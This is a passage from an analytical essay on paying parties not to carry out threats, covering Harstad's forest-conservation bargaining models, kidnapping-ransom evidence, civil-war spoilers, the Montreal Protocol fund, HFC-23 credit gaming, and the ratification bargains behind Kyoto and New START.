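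Harstad's result depends on the buyer being free not to negotiate. If the buyer had to negotiate, the two sides would agree at once. In theory, a deadline could also lead to immediate payment. With the numbers above, the buyer would pay now if missing today's chance meant waiting nine periods for the next one. Receiving 5 after nine periods is worth 1.94 today, so the seller would rather take its 2 and act. But if the buyer did miss the deadline, both sides would prefer to set a new one, which is why Harstad gives this outcome little weight.

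Having more buyers makes the problem worse. In an earlier version of the model, Harstad (2011) finds that if several buyers decide simultaneously, the only outcome in which they all behave alike is one where none of them pays and the seller acts immediately. The nine towns would therefore be wise to agree beforehand which of them will negotiate.

A buyer that doesn't want to own a forest can rent it, paying the owner not to cut it for one period at a time. *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016) concludes that renting is better than buying only when the seller would gain a lot from cutting the forest and the buyer would find it expensive to protect. This would explain why governments and charities buy conservation land at home but rent it abroad.

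However, renting never ends the danger. Suppose the rent is 0.5 a period, which is worth 5 if it continues forever. Under the 2013 formulas, the buyer rents in 44 percent of periods, and the seller cuts down the forest in 9 percent of the others. The forest then has about a 35 percent chance of surviving 20 periods, and a lower chance of surviving longer. Most payments for restraint in technology resemble rent, because a government that stops a programme usually keeps the people who know how to restart it.

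### When other claimants are watching

In Harstad's model, the seller already has a hostage. Harstad deliberately leaves out how a buyer's reputation affects the number of hostages people take, which was the problem on the tributary.

The best statistics on whether concessions encourage threats come from kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they concede. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more from 1978 to 2013. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, quotes Sandler's summary that governments are "essentially trading one for one", since each hostage freed by a concession leads to about one more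 abduction.

Countries known for making concessions to kidnappers and countries known for refusing differed less than their reputations suggest. Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that, from 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 24 percent of cases involving citizens of ten countries known for conceding, and in just under 11 percent of cases involving Americans or Britons. Estimates based on these groups therefore compare countries that sometimes conceded with countries that conceded about half as often.

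Jenkins doubts that refusing to pay protects a country's citizens. Between 1970 and 2016, terrorists kidnapped 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans, so the two countries with the clearest policies against paying had the most victims. These totals can't show that refusal failed because, as he admits, they may simply reflect how many people from each country were abroad, and where. Sandler expects Americans to be the leading target under any policy, but thinks more of them would be kidnapped if their government paid.

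Jenkins cites better evidence on how kidnappers choose their victims, a 2015 West Point study of jihadist kidnappings. The study found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but apparently not who was taken. The kidnappers killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. France, which the press often accuses of paying ransoms, saw no discernible rise in kidnappings.

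Both findings could be right. If kidnappers seize whoever is within reach and only afterwards find out who will pay, one government's ransom funds kidnappings that endanger everyone. A government that refuses to pay bears all the harm of refusing, while people of every nationality share the benefit. Refusal then works only if most potential payers refuse together.

Refusal can also shift the threat to other targets. After Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, which guerrillas in Argentina could get from one kidnapping. Jenkins thinks kidnappings decline mainly when the authorities catch the kidnappers and break up their groups.

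Unlike kidnappers, governments that can block an agreement can't be arrested, so the remedy Jenkins favours is unavailable. There are also far fewer of them, because a country can't build a leading AI industry just to be paid for restraining it. If a threat is hard to create, the payers have less to fear from imitators than from the same veto holder coming back with another demand. If it is easy to create, as when any member can object under a consensus rule, they should expect imitators as well.

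### Who can be bought off

Mediators in civil wars face the same problem when an armed group threatens to wreck a peace agreement. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Stedman argues that the right response depends on what the group wants. A "limited" spoiler has a fixed goal, such as security for its members or a share of government posts, and will stop if it gets that. A "total" spoiler wants all the power and will treat any concession as a step towards it. A "greedy" spoiler expands or reduces its goals depending on the losses and risks involved in pursuing them, so a payment may lead it to demand more.

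Stedman therefore recommends inducements for limited spoilers, force or exclusion for total spoilers, and a combination of rewards, firm rules and penalties for greedy ones. In Mozambique, the UN set up a fund to help the rebel movement Renamo become a political party, and Renamo took part in the 1994 election instead of returning to war.

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major reply in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that a group's type is a poor guide to its aims, which depend on what it has the power to get. A group with total ambitions may accept a modest deal while it is weak, and one with modest ambitions may demand more when its opponents falter. They argue that mediators should therefore watch the balance of power and change what the group stands to gain or lose. Their argument fits actors who can block a safety agreement better than Stedman's does, because a government can demand more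 as its programme advances, even if its leaders' goals haven't changed.

Violence does seem to bring rewards. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) used data on civil wars and found that rebel groups that carried out more terror attacks were more likely to get talks and won more concessions. Thomas argues that the attacks force governments to conciliate because governments can't win while the attacks continue. But stronger groups might be both more violent and better at bargaining, which would explain some of this pattern.

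Scholars of foreign policy have had a similar dispute about "carrots", or rewards offered to another state. Daniel Drezner identifies two obstacles to using them in *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999). No court enforces bargains between governments, so whichever side delivers first can be cheated. A government that expects further disputes also fears that paying will strengthen its opponent and invite new demands. Drezner therefore expects carrots to work mainly between democracies, or inside institutions that make promises easier to trust. Two adversaries negotiating over dangerous technology have neither advantage.

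Thomas Bernauer and Dieter Ruloff take a more favourable view in *The Politics of Positive Incentives in Arms Control* (1999), an edited volume on when rewards have helped secure arms control. Miroslav Nincic, in *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (2011), distinguishes rewards for a particular act from rewards meant to change what the other country wants. Opening trade, for instance, can create exporters who would lose money if relations broke down, and who will therefore press their government to keep the agreement.

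If Nincic is right, a well-chosen payment makes later consent cheaper. In Harstad's model, however, a seller that developed eco-tourism in its forest would gain less from cutting it down, so the buyer would pay less often and the seller would be worse off. Similarly, a government that wants to keep being paid may accept cash but refuse the trade that would give its own citizens a reason to prefer restraint. Nincic's approach is therefore most promising when the exporters can gain influence with or without their government's support.

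### Four ways to design the payment

Fixing the baseline early removes the reward for enlarging the threat. Under the contract Harstad describes, Norway pays Guyana $5 per ton of carbon dioxide, at 100 tons per hectare, for each hectare by which deforestation falls below a baseline that the two governments partly negotiated. Raising that baseline by 1,000 hectares would therefore earn Guyana $500,000 without reducing deforestation. If the payers instead base it on records from before anyone discussed payment, a new road or factory can't increase what they owe.

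The party being paid must not know the baseline date in advance. If the nine towns announce in January that they will pay according to this year's discharge, the factory has until December to increase it. Critics accused chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying the waste gas HFC-23 of doing something similar. An old baseline avoids this problem, but it underpays a country that had real plans to expand, and that country may refuse to sign.

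Paying in instalments, each after a verified step, limits what either side can lose if the other stops. Suppose the upstream town has five production lines and receives a million for each one it dismantles. If the deal collapses after two, the town has two million and has lost two lines, and the payers have a somewhat cleaner river. The next instalment also gives the town a reason to continue. Each step should be hard to reverse. Monthly payments for keeping lines idle would leave the threat intact, because the town could restart them.

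The trusted third party that Kerr and colleagues recommend would guard against what went wrong in the Solomon Islands. Because the payers would already have handed over the money, they would also have no reason to wait to see whether the seller will keep refraining without being paid.

Under general eligibility rules, the payers decide in advance who qualifies and for how much, then pay everyone who meets the conditions. The nine towns might offer a fixed sum per worker to any town that had a factory before a certain date and has signed the agreement. A town gains nothing by obstructing more than its neighbours, and the tributary town's new factory doesn't qualify. Requiring a signature also reverses the incentive Hoel and Schneider found, because a country can no longer collect payments more easily by staying outside the agreement.

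Such rules are expensive because they pay some towns that would have signed for nothing. They may also offer too little to a town with unusually high costs. If the others make an exception for that town, every town has a reason to claim unusual costs too. The rule needs a way to check costs, or a formula based on something a town can't easily change, such as past employment.

A usable fallback lowers the price, as the nine towns' filters did, and in Harstad's model a lower price makes a deal more likely. Suppose a fallback cuts the buyer's loss in the forest example from 10 to 6. If the two sides split the gain from a deal in the same proportion as before, the price falls from 5 to 3.5. The buyer then pays in 15 percent of periods instead of 7 percent, and the chance that payment comes before the seller carries out the threat rises from 47 to 59 percent.

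The price has to fall for this to work. If the seller insists on 5, a buyer with filters has less reason to pay it, and in Harstad's model the seller acts in a third of unpaid periods instead of 9 percent of them. The payers should therefore renegotiate the price once they have the fallback, and make sure the seller knows they have it. The upstream town will not accept less if the downstream towns have designed a filter plant but can't afford to run it.

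## The ozone treaty's fund and the credits for destroying HFC-23

Payers have twice had to guard against refrigerant factories being built or run in order to be paid for stopping. Under the ozone treaty, governments paid developing countries the cost of giving up a chemical, while companies paid the market price for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, under a climate treaty. That price was at times about 40 times the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories made more of it as a result.

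### Why the ozone treaty needed China and India

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. It took effect in January 1989 without China or India.

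Neither China nor India could stop other countries from adopting the treaty, but together they could defeat its purpose. They used few CFCs at the time, but they had 37 percent of the world's population, or about two billion people, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). If each of those people had come to use 0.3 kilograms a year, the treaty's ceiling for developing countries that joined, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* puts consumption in 1986 at 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone. Halving that would have saved 580,000 tonnes, a reduction that China and India could have cancelled entirely by buying refrigerators.

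At a 1989 conference in London, the two governments asked industrial countries for a fund to help them switch to more expensive substitutes. They indicated that signing would be difficult until they had the fund, according to a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. They also wanted access to the substitutes, which Western chemical companies were spending millions to develop.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the fund. The negotiators argued over technology for several days before finding wording both sides could accept. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, then said she would urge her government to join. China had made a similar announcement the day before.

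### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

Industrial countries pay into the Multilateral Fund roughly in proportion to their UN dues. Only developing countries that have joined the treaty can receive the money, which avoids the problem Hoel and Schneider found.

The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra money a factory spends to give up the chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $800,000 of new machinery, pays $150,000 more for substitute chemicals during the changeover, and saves $50,000 on maintenance. Its incremental cost is $900,000. If $200,000 of the machinery spending goes toward making more refrigerators, the grant falls to $700,000.

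An Executive Committee of seven industrial and seven developing countries reviews the applications and agrees on the costs. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither the payers nor the recipients can impose a formula on the other.

The Committee also refuses to pay for converting production lines installed after July 1995, which rules out the tributary town's scheme.

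As well as payments, developing countries received ten more years than industrial countries to eliminate CFCs, and they could increase their CFC use for part of that time. The delay cost the payers nothing, but it did additional damage to the ozone layer.

The parties budgeted $160 million for the Fund's first three years and allowed for up to another $80 million if more countries joined, mainly China and India. In June 1991, at the meeting where China said it would join, they raised the total to $200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992.

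Those sums were only a first instalment. The parties agree a new budget every three years, and the Multilateral Fund lists $965 million for 2024 to 2026. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Dialogue Earth found that Chinese companies had received more than a billion dollars, over a third of the total at the time. The parties are due to negotiate the budget for 2027 to 2029 in November 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Funding has grown partly because the parties have created new obligations by repeatedly adding chemicals to the treaty and shortening its deadlines.

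### How much the trade restrictions contributed

The 1987 text also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Bans on products containing CFCs were to follow. The restrictions were meant to keep manufacturers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

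The timing suggests that the Fund persuaded China and India. Both countries refused to sign the treaty when it already included the trade restrictions and the ten-year delay, then changed their position within days of the agreement on money and technology. Seventeen countries acceded over the following year, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Down To Earth calls the Fund "pivotal" in securing ratification by developing countries. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the rules on technology.

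But the cost of staying outside the treaty was rising over the same months. The import ban had just begun, and at the London meeting the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. A country that stayed out would soon have been unable to export its refrigerators to its richest customers.

The money was also modest compared with what recipients said they needed. India's programme would cost about $1.6 billion, but only $24 million was approved in its first four years, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's complaint in 1992 that a great many countries had not paid their contributions. The promise on technology was disappointing too. One business group reported in the India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* that foreign manufacturers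 would share their know-how only in return for majority stakes in Indian companies. India would have had good grounds to leave if money and technology had been its only reasons for joining.

The most plausible explanation is that the trade restrictions and the Fund worked together. The restrictions made staying outside the treaty less attractive, which reduced the payment needed for consent to an amount the industrial countries were willing to provide. The Fund then paid China and India enough for them to accept. For a small country that imported all its CFCs, the trade restrictions alone may have been sufficient.

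### A waste gas worth more than the product

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, set emission limits for industrial countries only. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) lets projects in developing countries earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they keep out of the air. A company that buys the credit can emit one more tonne.

The largest suppliers of credits included factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that harms the ozone layer less than CFCs do. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 also produces 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23, an unwanted gas that the CDM counted as 11,700 times as damaging as carbon dioxide. Most producers in industrial countries already destroyed their HFC-23 voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it.

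A furnace can destroy nearly all the HFC-23 for about €3,000 a tonne, including the cost of the equipment. At €10 a credit, destroying a tonne earned €117,000. A factory with a typical waste rate of 3 percent made about 33 tonnes of refrigerant for each tonne of HFC-23, and could sell that refrigerant for about €53,000. The waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. Without a limit on credits, a factory could have thrown the refrigerant away and still made money.

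CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group, reported that nineteen HFC-23 projects had received about half of all the CDM's credits. The factories expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth about €800 million at €10 each. Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year.

China's government taxed its factories' revenue from the credits at 65 percent. It could have ordered the factories to destroy the gas, but that might have ended the credits, because the CDM pays only for reductions that would not have happened anyway. The government was the one authority that could have solved the problem cheaply, and the scheme gave it a financial reason not to.

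Öko-Institut (2004), a German environmental research institute, warned early on that the crediting rules were likely to raise global emissions. The CDM's Executive Board, which issues the credits, later restricted them to existing factories and limited them using records from 2000 to 2004. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in those years, and only at its lowest annual waste rate or 3 percent, whichever was less.

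Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that the programme became public in 2003, so factory managers still had time to raise their output before the period closed. Fourteen of the 19 factories had their highest output in the period's final year, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*. The Board's technical panel adds in its report that growing demand for refrigerant could also explain these peaks.

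### Waste output that followed the crediting rules

Better evidence comes from *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011), which found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they had used up their credits for the year and could not earn more by destroying it.

CDM Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) identifies two such factories, one in China and one in Mexico. The Chinese factory's lowest annual waste rate before the scheme was 1.64 percent. Over five months in 2008 and 2009, when it could not earn credits, the rate averaged 1.1 percent. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* shows that the factory's refrigerant output stayed within the usual range during those months. A fall in production therefore does not explain the drop, and the factory could evidently have kept its waste lower all along.

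Another factory made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit for credits. It then cut production or shut down until the first day of the new crediting year. The panel counted 12 factories that stopped production at the limit. It confirmed CDM Watch's claims about specific factories but found that others behaved differently. It also noted that some might have scheduled their annual maintenance for those weeks.

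Russian factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, a parallel Kyoto scheme for countries with emission limits. The host government could approve projects with little international oversight. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then produced more waste gas than ever before.

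Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes the study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss behind this finding. At one factory, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2 percent of useful output before the credits to 16.9 percent afterwards, without a corresponding rise in useful output. Schneider estimates that the Russian factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits.

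Stricter rules may not help if the payer won't apply them when the time comes. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article of the same name, illustrates this with a game. A factory will emit 100 tonnes without a furnace and 20 with one. Without the prospect of credits, its owner would have chosen another business that emits 10. Once the factory is running, the Board issues 80 credits, because refusing them would mean emissions of 100 tonnes instead of 20. The owner expects this and builds the factory, so the scheme doubles emissions from 10 tonnes to 20.

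Calel's game leaves out the buyers of the credits. If they use all 80 credits to emit 80 more tonnes, total emissions are 100 tonnes whether or not the Board gives in, so the Board has no environmental reason to give in. Its weakness in the game therefore depends on counting only the factory's emissions. Calel suggests that if the Board cannot credibly promise to refuse, a multilateral fund should pay for such reductions directly.

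### The case for the credits

The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, published a defence of them, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2010), a campaign group that disputes the defence. Munnings and colleagues offer a more detailed defence. They point out that the limits stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so a factory might destroy gas for which it earned nothing. Judging the scheme requires weighing those unpaid reductions against the unearned credits.

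Munnings and colleagues estimated what 12 factories in China and Mexico would have emitted from 2006 to 2013 without the credit scheme. In their middle scenario, the factories earned credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would never have released, and destroyed about the same amount without credit. Because the two amounts cancel out, the researchers argue that the critics exaggerated the damage.

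However, the result depends on how fast emissions would have grown. If furnaces had spread without the scheme, the unearned credits would exceed the unpaid reductions by about 8,000 tonnes. If they had not spread, and emissions had kept growing, the unpaid reductions would exceed the unearned credits by 34,000 tonnes. The middle scenario uses a growth rate suggested by one industry expert. Nobody can observe the true rate, so the study shows only that the scheme may have done no net harm.

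The study also does not weaken the objection to the price. Even if every credit had matched a real reduction, the buyers would still have paid far more than the reductions cost. Munnings and colleagues themselves say that direct funding would be more cost-effective.

### The ban, the threat to vent and the Kigali Amendment

The European Commission banned companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand did the same from December 2012. The factories then had a reason to switch off the furnaces that destroyed the gas. Munnings and colleagues warn that if all the factories left the scheme, they would release gas equivalent to about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

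In November 2011 the Environmental Investigation Agency accused China of demanding a climate ransom. An official of the country's CDM fund had reportedly said that factories would stop burning HFC-23 if nobody could trade the credits. The threat was credible, because these factories had released the gas before anyone paid them. Some payment for burning gas they would have produced anyway was therefore compensation for the expense. But the furnaces were already in place, so only the running costs remained, and CDM Watch's estimate of these works out at under $1,000 a tonne. Anything above that was profit. If a factory made extra gas to earn credits, it was creating a danger in order to be paid for removing it.

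In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of HFCs as refrigerants. It also requires members that make HCFC-22 to destroy their HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. Factories in those countries now have a legal duty to destroy the gas, regardless of the price of credits, and the Multilateral Fund can pay the cost in developing countries.

Compliance with the obligation still needs checking, and governments' own reports are not enough. Atmospheric measurements put global HFC-23 emissions in 2018 at a record high, although China and India had reported large reductions. The requirement had not yet taken effect, so the measurements are little evidence of whether the amendment works.

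### Cost and price for the same tonne

One tonne of HFC-23 at a credit price of €10 shows how far apart the two methods are:

| | Payment at cost | Payment at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for destroying the tonne | €3,000 | €117,000 |
| Left after paying for destruction | nothing | €114,000 |
| Left after China's 65 percent tax as well | nothing | €38,000 |
| Carbon dioxide that buyers may emit in return | none | 11,700 tonnes |

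An owner who is paid only the cost of destruction has no reason to produce another tonne, but one who is paid the market price for credits gains from every tonne the rules allow. The last row matters just as much, because a credit lets someone else emit the equivalent of what was destroyed, while a payment from the fund does not.

The market price can also be too low. If credits sell for less than about 26 cents each, they no longer cover the €3,000 cost, and the Chinese tax raises this threshold to about 73 cents. The price of the Russian factories' credits fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 in 2015, according to Scientific American. A factory may therefore stop destroying the gas because demand for credits has collapsed, even though the gas is as harmful as before.

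The high price did have advantages. Every eligible factory joined, without a committee having to examine its accounts, and the money came from companies that needed credits. Direct funding needs a government willing to pay, and an owner may exaggerate costs or see little point in applying for a grant that leaves no profit. The money can also arrive slowly, as it did in India.

A compromise is to issue credits for only part of the waste. CDM Watch proposed crediting waste only up to 0.2 percent of refrigerant output. At a waste rate of 3 percent, that would cut the payment for our tonne to €7,800, which would still cover the furnace. Plants would then earn nothing for producing extra waste and very little for producing extra refrigerant. The Board later chose a limit of 1 percent, which would have paid €39,000 for the same tonne.

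Paying by cost still leaves some reasons to inflate a baseline. In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, and set each developing country's limit from its average use and production in 2009 and 2010. This gave governments more than two years in which expanding their HCFC industry would raise their limit. The Fund's Committee removed part of that incentive by refusing to pay to convert HCFC production lines installed after September 2007, but a larger industry still meant a higher limit.

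## Kyoto and New START: concessions to win ratification

The Kyoto Protocol, under which the HFC-23 factories earned their credits, nearly failed to come into force. Governments adopted it in December 1997, but from 2001 it could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify it until November 2004. Before ratifying, Russia obtained a larger credit for its forests and the European Union's support for its application to join the World Trade Organization (WTO).

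Six years later President Obama needed Republican votes in the Senate to ratify New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. He promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. In both cases a ratification rule created the veto, and the concessions included more of what the treaty was meant to restrain.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

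Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it. Under article 25, in the text published by the United Nations, they also had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Finding 55 countries was easy, because the treaty set no limits for developing ones. The second condition gave large emitters more weight:

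| Country | Share of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
| Australia | 2.1% |
| All others | 35.9% |

At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by industrialized countries accounting for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Without the United States, the others still accounted for 63.9 percent. After the United States refused to ratify, Russia had a formal veto, because losing it as well would leave 46.5 percent. Japan narrowly lacked a veto, since the total without it and the United States was 55.4 percent. When Australia also refused in 2002, Japan could have blocked the treaty too, but it ratified that June.

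In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not those of developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush abandoned it in 2001. The American refusal meant that the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

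### Allowances for emissions that had already stopped

Kyoto set each industrialised country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Union had to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 8 percent below that level, while Russia only had to avoid exceeding it. The Soviet economy had since collapsed, and by the time of the conference Russia was emitting over a third less than in 1990.

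Suppose the upstream factory discharged 100 barrels of solvent in the base year, then lost a third of its customers and now discharges 67. If its limit is 100, it can sell a town downstream permission to discharge 33 barrels above the town's own limit. The factory has done nothing to clean up, and if the town uses it all, the river receives 33 more barrels than if the town had kept to its limit.

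Russia received allowances for about 16.6 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over the five years. With emissions about a third below the 1990 level, it would have some 5.5 billion tonnes to spare, a surplus that critics called "hot air". This was about three times the reduction promised by the 15 countries then in the European Union, which had agreed to emit about 1.7 billion tonnes less over those years than they would have at the base-year rate.

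Russia received these allowances in 1997 to induce it to accept a limit at all, not in return for its vote, which was not yet decisive. The American withdrawal then strengthened Russia's position but reduced the value of its allowances, since the United States had been the most likely large buyer.

The other governments offered more in 2001. Countries could count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, up to a maximum set for each. In July the negotiators set Russia's maximum at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia objected, and in November they raised it to 33 million, equivalent to 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The increase allowed Russia to count about 280 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide over the five years.

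Additional allowances were a poor incentive for Russia, which already had far more than it could expect to sell. Each extra one would push the price down further. Japan and Canada, which had to make real cuts, gained more from the forest credits they received in the same talks.

### Russia trades one veto for another

Russia wanted to join the WTO. DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* explains that every existing member can insist on a separate agreement with an applicant. The European Union could therefore block Russia's entry, just as Russia could block Kyoto.

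A Carnegie Endowment analysis (April 2004) suggested that President Putin promise to ratify Kyoto and raise gas prices if the Europeans accepted Russia's WTO application. According to the analysis, Kyoto would not hold back Russian growth, so Putin could treat ratification purely as a matter of foreign policy. The Russian economics ministry already wanted to use Kyoto as a bargaining chip, according to a WWF campaigner cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*.

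The two sides settled the WTO terms at a summit in Moscow on 21 May. Russia agreed to double its domestic gas price in stages by 2010, according to the India Environment Portal's *Conditional support*. The Europeans had regarded the low price as a subsidy to Russian industry. They did not get everything they wanted on energy, as Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) reported, but Putin promised to speed up ratification.

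Putin denied that Russia's WTO bid and Kyoto were linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. But in the same remarks he said the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. Space Daily reported that the EU had itself linked the two. Putin's denial is not very persuasive, because both sides acted as if there were a trade.

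In remarks quoted in Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004), Putin also warned that he could not guarantee ratification, because the decision was up to parliament. His party controlled parliament, however, so parliament's veto was "absorbed" in Tsebelis's sense. The lower house approved the treaty in October, and Russia's ambassador handed the documents to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan in November, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* records. Kyoto took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

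Russia lost almost nothing by ratifying a limit so far above its emissions, so it needed almost no compensation. It could ask for more only because the Europeans needed the treaty, and most of what it received was therefore a reward for holding out. Still, the final exchange did no damage to the climate. Higher gas prices would, if anything, have encouraged Russians to waste less gas. The Europeans also promised only what they could deliver, their own consent to Russia's WTO membership. Russia still had to satisfy other members and did not join until 2012.

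### What became of the surplus

Kyoto would have done little to reduce other countries' emissions if they had bought all of Russia's spare allowances, but many chose not to. The European Union did not let companies use the allowances in its carbon market, and governments were reluctant to be seen paying for reductions caused by an economic collapse. Japan did buy surplus allowances, mainly from Ukraine and the Czech Republic, under contracts that required the sellers to spend the money on environmental projects.

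Some of the surplus also reached the market as credits under Joint Implementation, the scheme used by the Russian waste-gas factories. A country had to cancel one of its own allowances for each credit it issued. This would have made most governments careful about approving exaggerated claims, but a government with billions of spare allowances had much less to lose by approving them.

At the end of 2012 the industrialised countries still held unused allowances for more than ten billion tonnes by most estimates, and Russia had the largest share. Kyoto's original rules let them carry these allowances into the next period. At a conference in Doha that December, governments restricted this in several ways:

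- A country could use old allowances only if it accepted a new limit for 2013 to 2020 and then exceeded it.
- It could buy other countries' old allowances only up to 2 percent of its own total for the first period, and the likeliest buyers declared that they would not buy any.
- If a country's new limit was above its average emissions for 2008 to 2010, it lost the difference.

The last rule replaced a baseline from before the Soviet collapse with a recent one, so a country could no longer create a new surplus by accepting a limit above its current emissions. Because Russia took no new limit, it could not use its old surplus under the treaty.

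Russia, Ukraine and Belarus objected at Doha to decisions that took back an allowance from them, but the conference president declared the decisions adopted anyway. The three countries still had a veto over the agenda for part of the UN climate talks in Bonn. They used it the following June, and that part of the talks lost almost its entire two-week session.

### Nine Republican votes for New START

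New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (long-range warheads ready for use) on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. In December 2010 Democrats and their independent allies held 58 seats, so Obama needed nine Republican votes. He would need 14 once the newly elected senators took their seats in January.

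Republican senators set their conditions for New START before there was a treaty to vote on. On 15 December 2009, 41 senators, including the entire Republican minority, wrote to Obama with requirements for modernising the nuclear weapons complex, as a colleague later recalled in the Congressional Record (2010). Defeating a treaty takes 34 votes, so the signatories had seven more than they needed.

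In May 2010 the administration sent the Senate the treaty and a plan to spend $80 billion over ten years on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads. Another $100 billion would go to the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. In November the administration raised the NNSA figure to more than $85 billion. According to The Moscow Times (2010), the increase was meant to satisfy Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republicans' chief negotiator on the issue, before the Democrats lost seats.

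Kyl would not commit himself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he still opposed a vote that year, although Obama, after consulting him, had agreed to request another $4.1 billion over five years. Kyl could wait for the new Senate and Obama could not, so Kyl could ask for more, as can the side that loses less from delay in Winter and Nunnari's committee models.

In *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, a memo to Republican colleagues, Kyl and Corker (2010) said they could not support cuts in nuclear forces without adequate modernisation. The administration then found a way to get votes without Kyl's support. On 16 December four senators who helped decide federal spending, two from each party, wrote to Obama offering to vote for the treaty and for modernisation funding if he would put the money in his budgets. He agreed by letter four days later. One of the four,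 the Republican Lamar Alexander, said in a speech that without modernisation a smaller arsenal might turn out to be "a collection of wet matches". He had both letters printed with the speech in the Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010).

The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Kyl voted against it.

### Whether the pledge bought the treaty

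In *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposed the spending, describes the money as a response to Republican demands. Kyl, on the other side of the debate, similarly told the Senate in January 2011 that modernisation and missile defence had both been "closely tied" to its support (Congressional Record, *New START Treaty*, 2011). The order of events is consistent with this, because the letter from the 41 senators came before the administration published its first increase in February 2010.

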